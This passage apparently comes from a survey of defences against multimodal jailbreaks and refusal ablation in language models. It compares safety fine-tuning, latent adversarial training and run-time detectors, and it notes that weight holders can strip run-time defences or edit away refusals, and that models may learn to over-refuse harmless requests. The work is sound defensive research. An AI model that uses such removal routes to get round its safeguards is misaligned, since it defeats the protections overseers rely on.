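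Training changes the weights, so it needs no extra step when the model runs. The simplest approach is to fine-tune on harmful requests paired with images. Guo and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with 1,000 examples from VLGuard, the dataset introduced in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. Average attack success on Omni-SafetyBench fell from 65.7% to 36.1%, and OmniBench accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.6%. But the attack success rate for video rose from 65.6% to 72.8%, so training on images didn't protect against attacks that used video. ReGap had a lower average attack success rate, although fine-tuning on more than 1,000 examples might have worked better.

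This kind of fine-tuning makes a model refuse more requests but doesn't necessarily protect those refusals from ablation. Varying the opening words of the refusals, as Labunets did, offers some protection.

A more direct method removes the refusal direction, or otherwise disturbs the activations, during training and rewards the model for still refusing harmful requests. The model then has to rely on other information to refuse. Latent adversarial training, the subject of *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, uses this general idea with disturbances chosen to cause bad behaviour. The model may learn to refuse harmless requests too, since refusing everything would also earn the reward. Developers therefore need to include harmless requests in the training and check how many the finished model refuses.

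Young's results for Gemma 4 show that resistance to one removal method may not extend to others, so a model trained to withstand the loss of a single direction could still fail against a different method.

### Hosted services and downloaded weights

How much these defences help depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts the model can correct activations, run a detector, and filter inputs and outputs, and a user who sends text and images cannot switch them off. An adversarial image made on a downloaded copy must still work against the defended service.

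JRS-Rem, ReGap, MARS and HiddenDetect are added at run time, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without them. A developer could build a fixed correction into the published model, but the holder could edit it out. A run-time defence therefore gives no protection against a holder who wants harmful answers, however well it scores in tests.

JRS-Rem can still help people who hold a model's weights and want the defence. For example, a school that runs an open-weight model for its pupils could add JRS-Rem to protect against jailbreak images that the pupils upload. A business that rents access to someone else's model can't add it, because the business sees only the inputs and outputs. It could instead use something like AdaShield's safety instruction or a filter on the answers.

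Of the three kinds of defence, only training stays with the weights when someone downloads them. That person can still fine-tune the model again or edit its weights, as people already do to remove refusals. Training the model to be harder to alter can increase the effort and skill this takes, which may deter some people. But once one person succeeds, they can share the altered copy, and everyone who downloads it avoids that effort.
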